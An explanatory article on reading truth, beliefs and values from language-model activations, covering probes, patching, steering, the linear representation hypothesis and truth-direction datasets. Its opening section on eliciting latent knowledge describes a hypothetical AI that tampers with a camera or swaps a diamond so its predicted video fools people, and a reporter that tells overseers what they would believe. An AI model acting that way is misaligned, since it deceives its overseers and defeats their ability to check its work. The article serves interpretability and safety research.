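# Reading Beliefs, Truth and Values from the Internal Activations of Language Models

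## What does it mean to read a concept from a model's activations?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It gets from the text to the probabilities by computing long lists of numbers called activations, which it recomputes for each input. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used activations to study what information a neural network represents about its input. They began with simple properties, such as what object a photograph shows or whether a word is a noun, and have moved on to whether a statement is true, how good an outcome is and which of two outcomes a model prefers. In this research, reading a concept means finding a rule that computes the concept's value from the activations alone.

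Much of the interest in truth comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that a system's output may leave out something it has worked out internally. The Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the video doesn't show it.

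One possible remedy is to train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to check and label. Two very different reporters would match the labels on all of those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would give, so it is wrong whenever that person would be fooled. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to find truth inside a language model using statements that people have marked true or false.

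### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, the units it processes. Common words are often one token each, while others are split into several. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a typical tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word is one token and the full stop is another. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), this list has 4,096 entries.

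The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both as reading from a running vector at each position and adding their result back into it. They call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

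activation at layer ℓ = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

Eight positions and 32 layers give 256 such activations, a little over a million numbers for one short sentence.

Those numbers need not mean anything individually. The layers read from the residual stream and write to it through weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could therefore rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. So a model is more likely to represent a concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of all 4,096 numbers, than as any single number.

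Of the eight positions, researchers usually read the full stop. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction known as causal masking. The activations at "Paris" are the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Vietnam, so they cannot reflect whether the claim is true. The claim is complete only at the last word, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a practical reason to go one token further. When they plotted activations over the last word, statements sometimes clustered by the word itself, with those ending in "China" together whether true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that the architecture also favors the full stop, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone and anything that bears on the continuation has to reach that position.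 This makes the full stop a sensible place to look, but the model may not have worked out the statement's truth by then, or at all.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some property from activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a probe to every layer of image classification networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. The probes' error fell at almost every successive layer, even though the training objective rewards a linearly readable format only at the last layer.

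A linear probe for truth multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of zero gives p = 0.5. The list of weights w is the truth direction. Moving x along w raises p, while moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged. Researchers commonly fit w and b by logistic regression, using the values that make the labels of a set of known true and false statements most probable. They then test the result on statements that weren't used in the fitting.

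Difference in means gets a direction without any search. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new activation is w·(x − m), which amounts to setting b = −w·m. (Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, also ends in a linear probe.)

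Suppose that activations had two entries instead of 4,096. True statements centre on (3, 1) and false ones on (1, 1), and within each group both entries vary independently in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in means is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new statement produces the activation (2.6, 4). Subtracting the midpoint gives (0.6, 3), so the score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 3 = 1.2, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.77 that the statement is true. The second entry does not affect the score, even though it is three standard deviations from the centre of either group. A probe can therefore give an ordinary-looking probability for an activation quite unlike the data used to fit the probe.

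The probability of 0.77 also assumes that, within each group, the entries vary independently with a spread of 1. When this assumption fails, Marks and Tegmark correct the score with the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each entry varies within a group and how the entries vary together. The score becomes w·Σ⁻¹(x − m). If the two entries had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, for example, the effective weights would be about (2.67, −1.33), the same activation would score −2.4, and its probability would drop to 0.08. It drops because a high second entry would normally come with a high first entry, and 2.6 is low for a true statement whose second entry is 4. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. On other datasets, where the spread may differ, they use the plain difference.

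Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the two-entry example, it is 0.92. Because AUROC depends only on the ordering, a probe can reach 1 on a new dataset and still put every statement there above p = 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the ordering is almost completely reversed. In some early layers, a probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted to sentences like the Paris one had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. This means the probe's direction followed some property that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

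### Truth, correctness and belief

The phrase "truth probe" covers at least three targets, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

Marks and Tegmark study only whether a statement in the input is true, which is a fact about the world. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false no matter who wrote it or why. They exclude question answering, dishonest expressions of opinion, and text in which a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

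Whether a model answers a question correctly also depends on what it can do. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes probes that use activations recorded after the question but before the model starts to answer. Since there is no statement yet to be true or false, such a probe can detect only signs that the model is likely to answer correctly.

A model's beliefs are facts about the model, and they can differ from what is true of the world. If training has left the model with a popular misconception, an ideal belief probe would mark the misconception as true, while an ideal probe for worldly truth would mark it as false. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, show that the two targets differ in practice. They collected wrong answers that three mid-sized models had given to requests such as naming a politician born in New York City, to which one model answered Hillary Clinton.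 They kept only the errors that the same model could expose in a separate conversation, for instance by correctly answering where Clinton was born. Then they let the model continue from its wrong answer and recorded whether it took the answer back, which it did in at most about a quarter of cases.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions from other datasets. When they applied the probes to the models' own answers, the probes were poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes read a "momentary belief", which can contradict what the model retrieves when asked the question directly. If so, a low score for predicting correctness may not mean the probe is faulty, since the model may be treating its error as true at that point.

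Nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs to use as labels, so researchers use facts so well known that the model can be expected to have them right. On such facts, many different properties coincide. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties like being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners, which would fit the usual datasets as well as truth does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) names coherence and likelihood as further candidates. The model's next word is another, because on easy questions a model nearly always outputs what it takes to be true. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) therefore relies on training data built so that the model's output differs from what it takes to be true, partly through changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed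 before a conversation.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that separates true from false statements on held-out data shows only that the activations contain information about truth, or about something that accompanies it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio note that a layer can never add information about the input and can only put it in a more convenient form. Part of the probe's accuracy may also come from its own training. In their test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier's error fell from 8% to 2% when the images were first passed through layers with random, untrained weights.

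Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in use, which the word kept wherever it occurred. Nothing in the language model can correspond to random tags, so a probe can succeed on the control only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one, so there is much less reason to credit the flexible probe's accuracy to ELMo.

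*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control task looks nothing like language: "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, and the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. The method is also hard to apply to truth, because of a problem that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises about sentence-level properties in general. Words recur between training and test data but most statements do not, so a probe that had memorised random labels for the training statements could not use them on most test statements.

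Difference in means leaves little room for memorising, but the choice of examples can still cause errors. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being tested, by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that read like ordinary use. Directions from one pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the items, were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37. Even a direction constructed to carry no information about testing recovered a substantial part of the published scores. Noël did not test truth directions, though researchers build many of those the same way.

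None of these controls settles whether the model uses what the probe finds. Researchers fit a probe after the model has been trained, and they don't use the model's output to fit it. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data where a property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the models.

Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing them and observing the output. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position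 with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where a model keeps information about truth. Their prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label. They swapped activations one at a time for those from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". In LLaMA-2-13B, this pushed the output towards TRUE at three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to produce the label. The effect at the second place is the evidence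 for reading truth from the activations at the full stop. It is not conclusive by itself, because patching copies everything stored in an activation, which may include the word "Toronto".

Steering is more selective, because the researcher adds a multiple of one direction to the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Yang and Jia did this at the last token of an answer, using a difference-in-means direction computed from their general-knowledge questions. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero.

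Steering can also distinguish between probes that classify about equally well. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to sentences about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false translations TRUE as confidently as correct ones. The difference-in-means direction reached 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. But a difference-in-means direction fitted to probable and improbable text containing no true or false statements reached 0.70. Probability and truth correlate at 0.95 among those translations, so pushing towards "probable" may have much the same effect as pushing towards "true". Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but identifying what the direction represents requires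 sentences in which the candidate concepts, here truth and probability, differ. One example is "The city of Paris is not in France", where the most likely ending makes the sentence false.

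## Which concepts can be recovered with a linear map?

A linear probe can find a concept only if the model represents the concept along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models generally do this for high-level concepts. It grew out of work on word vectors around 2013, in which the vector from "man" to "woman" was roughly parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how three claims that researchers had grouped under this name are related: that the vectors between all such pairs share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others.

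### Reading and steering need different vectors

Their proofs concern the very end of the model. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a vector λ, and it holds a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(word)), so for any two words

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

Suppose that for every pair of words differing only in gender, the difference between their vectors points in the same direction, g. Then λ·g gives the log-odds of the female word, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. So g is a linear probe that needs no fitting, and it avoids a common fault of fitted probes. If the French texts in a probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe would partly measure whether a text is French, but g would not.

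Steering a concept has stricter requirements than reading it. Adding a vector s to λ changes the log-odds of every pair of words by the dot product of s with the difference between their vectors. To change gender alone, s must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalization. Suppose g is (1, 0) and the capitalization direction is (1, 1). Adding g raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on capitalization. The same vector can both read gender and change it alone only if g is perpendicular to the directions of all those other concepts.

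Training does not determine which directions are perpendicular, because multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and compensating in λ leaves every output probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept gives no information about the value of the other. This gives the steering vector s = Cov(γ)⁻¹g, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Linearity may be more robust than angles. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models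 with the same output distribution or in none.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, pairs of languages and word frequency, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. Steering also worked as predicted on the fragment "Long live the". The most likely next word was originally "king", but a strong enough push along the gender vector made "queen" the most likely and dropped "king" out of the top five.

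A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions and regular shapes in both papers appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This is a serious objection to the geometric evidence, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that word pairs share a direction.

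The theorems don't apply to truth. They assume that the next word alone reveals the concept's value, but "France" can complete a true statement about Paris or a false one about Denver. The theorems also don't cover the middle layers, where most probes operate, so evidence about those layers has to come from experiments.

### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer model on 20 million transcripts of random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. Each move was one token, such as "A4", and the training data contained neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, since a model trained without games that began with one of the four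 possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the error of about 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. So the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

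Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". They chose labels from the current player's point of view because the model predicts the moves of both players in turn. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, but the translation isn't linear. A disc is black if it is mine and black is playing, or if it is yours and white is playing, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black is playing" can compute that.

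To test whether the model uses this board, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vectors to the activations to change the colour of one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Late in the game, however, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps by a shortcut that doesn't rely on the full board.

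Later work supports the linear interpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer model, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) finds that various language models trained on the game can identify board positions with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. This history is a reason to be cautious about negative results when probing for truth, because a linear probe can fail if the researcher's labels divide the concept differently from the way the model does.

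### Places, dates and sentiment

Unlike an Othello model, Llama-2 models read many kinds of text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Proximity error is the share of other items whose predictions are closer to an item's correct position than its own prediction is, so 0 is best and 0.5 is chance.

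| Data | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
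| News headlines, publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes predict hardly any better than linear ones. But a linear probe that predicts latitude well doesn't prove that the model has a direction for latitude. The model might only represent which country a place is in, and the probe could learn each country's latitude from the labels and add up the results. For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left an entire block, such as a country, state or century, out of the training data. Predictions of dates barely got worse. Errors for places in the world more than doubled but stayed far below chance level, and the probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model could also have features for regions that cross borders. In New York City, the probe did little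 better than chance on a missing borough.

They also found individual neurons whose activations correlate with these quantities. The activation of one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. When they fixed this activation at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a well-known song, film or book appeared changed.

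Sentiment is closer to the evaluative concepts discussed later. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template for short film reviews with positive or negative words and computed a sentiment direction in five ways, including difference in means, logistic regression and clustering without labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Since all five came from one template, their agreement does not show that another template would have given the same direction. But the direction does respond to more than single words. In "You never fail", the sentiment measured at "fail" is negative in early layers and positive in later ones.

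Tigges and colleagues tested how well the direction transfers by replacing each activation's component along it with the component from a review of the opposite sentiment. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, using the difference-in-means direction reversed 82% of predictions on the template reviews but only 17% on real ones. Using a direction optimized for its effect on the output reversed 100% on the template reviews and 54% on real ones. Removing the sentiment direction altogether eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews, and removing it only at the commas eliminated 36%. The model therefore stores much of the sentiment information at punctuation that has no sentiment of its own, which is consistent with the practice of reading truth at the full stop.

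### What a character in a story believes

In one story used by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both versions, but Noor believes it in the second. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct many such stories, each followed by a statement, and fitted linear probes to the output of every attention head, one of the parallel attention units in each layer. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it.

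Many heads gave good readings of whether the statement was true. For the character's belief, most heads were no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on whether it is true and whether Noor saw the swap, combined in the same way as "mine" and "black is playing" in Othello. A weighted sum of the two facts could not produce the answer, so the model itself has probably combined them.

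A probe's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well its direction steered the model. Without intervention, the model answered only 33% of two-option questions about false beliefs correctly. Adding the direction from the probe for the character's belief lowered this to 30%. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a single probe to both labels. Adding its direction for "the character believes it, but it is false" raised the score to 66%, but lowered the score on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

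Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the work to models of different sizes and kinds of training. They added control tasks, which serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags. They conclude that the models' representations of others' beliefs are more than by-products of spurious correlations and improve with model size and fine-tuning, but that small changes to the prompt can disrupt them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports linearly separable beliefs in models that also process video.

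The newest result raises doubt about whether "belief" is the right name for the concept. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The heads do this for false beliefs, but also for outdated photographs, which involve no beliefs, and in tasks that use no natural language. The direction that worked for Zhu and colleagues may therefore owe some of its effect to a general signal for "this does not match reality". Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

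### Finding directions without labels for each example

All of these probes need labelled examples. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a general recipe, representation reading, that can do without them. The researcher puts a range of texts into a template that asks the model about the concept: "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", then the text, then "The amount of happiness is". The next step is to record the activation at the last token of each prompt, arrange the prompts in pairs and subtract one activation from the other. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, write the last step as

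v = PCA(a_i − a_j),

where a_i and a_j are the activations for the two prompts in a pair, and PCA picks out the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. The product of v with a new activation is the reading. For something the model does, such as lying, each pair consists of a prompt that calls for the behavior and a reference prompt that does not. Zou and colleagues applied the recipe to truthfulness, morality, emotion, probability and utility, among others.

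Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as the wording of the template. The principal component captures whatever varies most among the differences, which may not be the concept in the template. If the happier texts also tend to be longer, the component may partly measure length. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to check which end means "more". Zou and colleagues prefer to avoid labels because labels import the annotators' biases, which would matter most if a model had information that the annotators lacked.

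Sparse autoencoders go further and do not name a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few pieces out of a large stock. Training minimizes

‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in ReLU(E·x)).

The matrix E turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and D adds up one direction for each number that remains. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many pieces. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count. Researchers then look at the texts where each piece is active and try to work out what it represents.

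The method assumes that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and using only a few at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this is mathematically possible, and that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if a linear readout has to recover every concept.

### Circles and curves

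In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the best-known exception to the hypothesis. They grouped autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. A circle is an exception because one coordinate constrains the other, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they count as two ordinary one-dimensional concepts.

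The circle also affects the output. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's.

They also compared the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B with a plain probe fitted to labelled prompts. In layer 8 the plain probe did slightly better, putting the target day ahead of the original by 2.58 in log-odds, against 2.01 for the autoencoder's plane. When they applied both to layer 6, the plain probe had lost its effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave 2.32. This favors autoencoders, though the evidence comes from one concept in one model.

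A linear map with two outputs can still recover the day. One direction is enough to single out Monday. If the circle has radius 1, Monday scores 1 along its own direction and its neighbours score 0.62. But the circle contradicts the claim that each concept has one direction along which its values lie in order. The circles for days, months and years ranked among the most irreducible of 1,000 groups of pieces in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and could not say why.

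*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) narrows the exception further by showing that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, rather than points on a continuous scale of time. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation a little towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases like "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so time of day has its own direction. When the prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation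 moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

Days are discrete, and a continuous quantity may be represented differently. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted curved shapes to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's representations of Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places. Several different functions of the release date could be read linearly, which means that the dates trace a curve through several dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe projects this curve onto a single direction, which is enough to estimate a date but doesn't fully describe how the model represents it.

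In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that if two kinds of input consistently affect a ReLU network's output differently, their activations must be linearly separable at some layer. However, the proof assumes that a single neuron is active for only one of the two kinds, and a network could spread the distinction over many neurons. They also show that two kinds of input can be linearly separable at one layer without affecting the output differently, because a later layer can erase the distinction.

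Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are. They cite the Othello board as an example of a nonlinear representation. Nanda and colleagues' relabelling undercuts that example, but the circles and curves are still evidence against the strong form. The weak form leaves open whether truth has a direction, so that has to be tested separately.

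## How is a truth direction found from labelled statements?

The most direct way to check whether truth has a direction is to fit a probe to statements that people have labelled true or false, then test it on statements about other topics. The researcher chooses the statements, layer, token and kind of probe. Each choice affects what a high score means, and the choice of statements probably matters most.

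### A classifier tested on topics it has not seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts. For every topic except general scientific facts, they started from a table. They took the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from the row for hydrogen, then replaced the number with one from another row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". True and false statements therefore use much the same words. ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

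Azaria and Mitchell recorded the activation at the last word of each statement in OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, at five of the 32 layers. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Because it could combine the activation's numbers nonlinearly, it could detect information about truth but did not identify a direction for it. They trained the probe on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so that memorising facts about companies, for example, would not help it classify statements about chemical elements.

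With Llama-2-7b, average accuracy on the held-out topics was 83% at layer 16 and 71% at the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy by topic ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about the elements. OPT-6.7b did best at layer 20, with an average of 71%. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked to label the statements directly. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the classifier could fit only 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so memorising cannot account for most of its success.

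The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. It rated about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were, and its accuracy at the best layer was 64%. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using some of the new statements, increased accuracy to 71%. Part of the problem was therefore that the original threshold did not suit the new kind of text.

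The best layer also changed, from 20 on the topic tests to 28 on the model's own statements. Trying several layers and reporting the best test score overestimates how well the probe works. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, avoids this by choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. Even that can mislead if the development set is too similar to the training data. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes classified plain sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 but ranked negated sentences in reverse until about layer 10. A development set of plain sentences would not have shown that these layers were worse than later ones.

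### Simpler statements and a visible direction

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth the same way across unrelated subjects, so they chose statements that their models were very likely to get right. Each of their curated datasets has a single topic and template. The statements in one are about which countries cities are in, those in another are about what Spanish words mean ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), and those in a third compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). For companion datasets, they inserted "not", replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two statements about cities with "and" or "or".

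They took care to remove clues to whether a statement was true. To make a false statement about a city, they picked a wrong country at random, weighted by how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, a statement ending in "China" might have been true more often than not. In the "and" dataset, each half is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so the whole statement is true half the time. They also tested their probes on three less tidy datasets from earlier work, which include debatable items such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true.

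Patching had shown that activations at the end of a statement affect the model's verdict, so Marks and Tegmark used the deepest layer where they did. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the activations at the full stop in layer 15. The location is less clear in the 70-billion-parameter model, where patching identified the end of the statement for statements about cities but not for translations.

Before fitting any probes, they plotted each dataset along its first two principal components. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, even though the directions were chosen without using the labels. This is partly a result of how the datasets were designed, because when every sentence has the same form and subject, little besides truth can cause large variation. The first component for cities also separated true from false statements in other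 datasets, including the less tidy ones, which is stronger evidence of a truth direction.

The number comparisons showed the clearest effect of model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. A feature such as "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, since it makes one kind of statement true and the other false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones along the same direction for both kinds. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, though three models from one family are limited evidence for a general rule.

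Testing a probe on a different dataset is stricter than testing it on the kind of statements it was fitted to. Probes fitted to number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in both of the larger models, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy the wording alone could explain by training classifiers on the statements' words and letter sequences, without any language model. These classifiers reached 97% to 99% within the number datasets, because a statement that begins "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A high probe score within those datasets is therefore weak evidence about the model. But the text classifier trained on numbers scored 49% on translations, which is chance level, while the published probes reached 97%.

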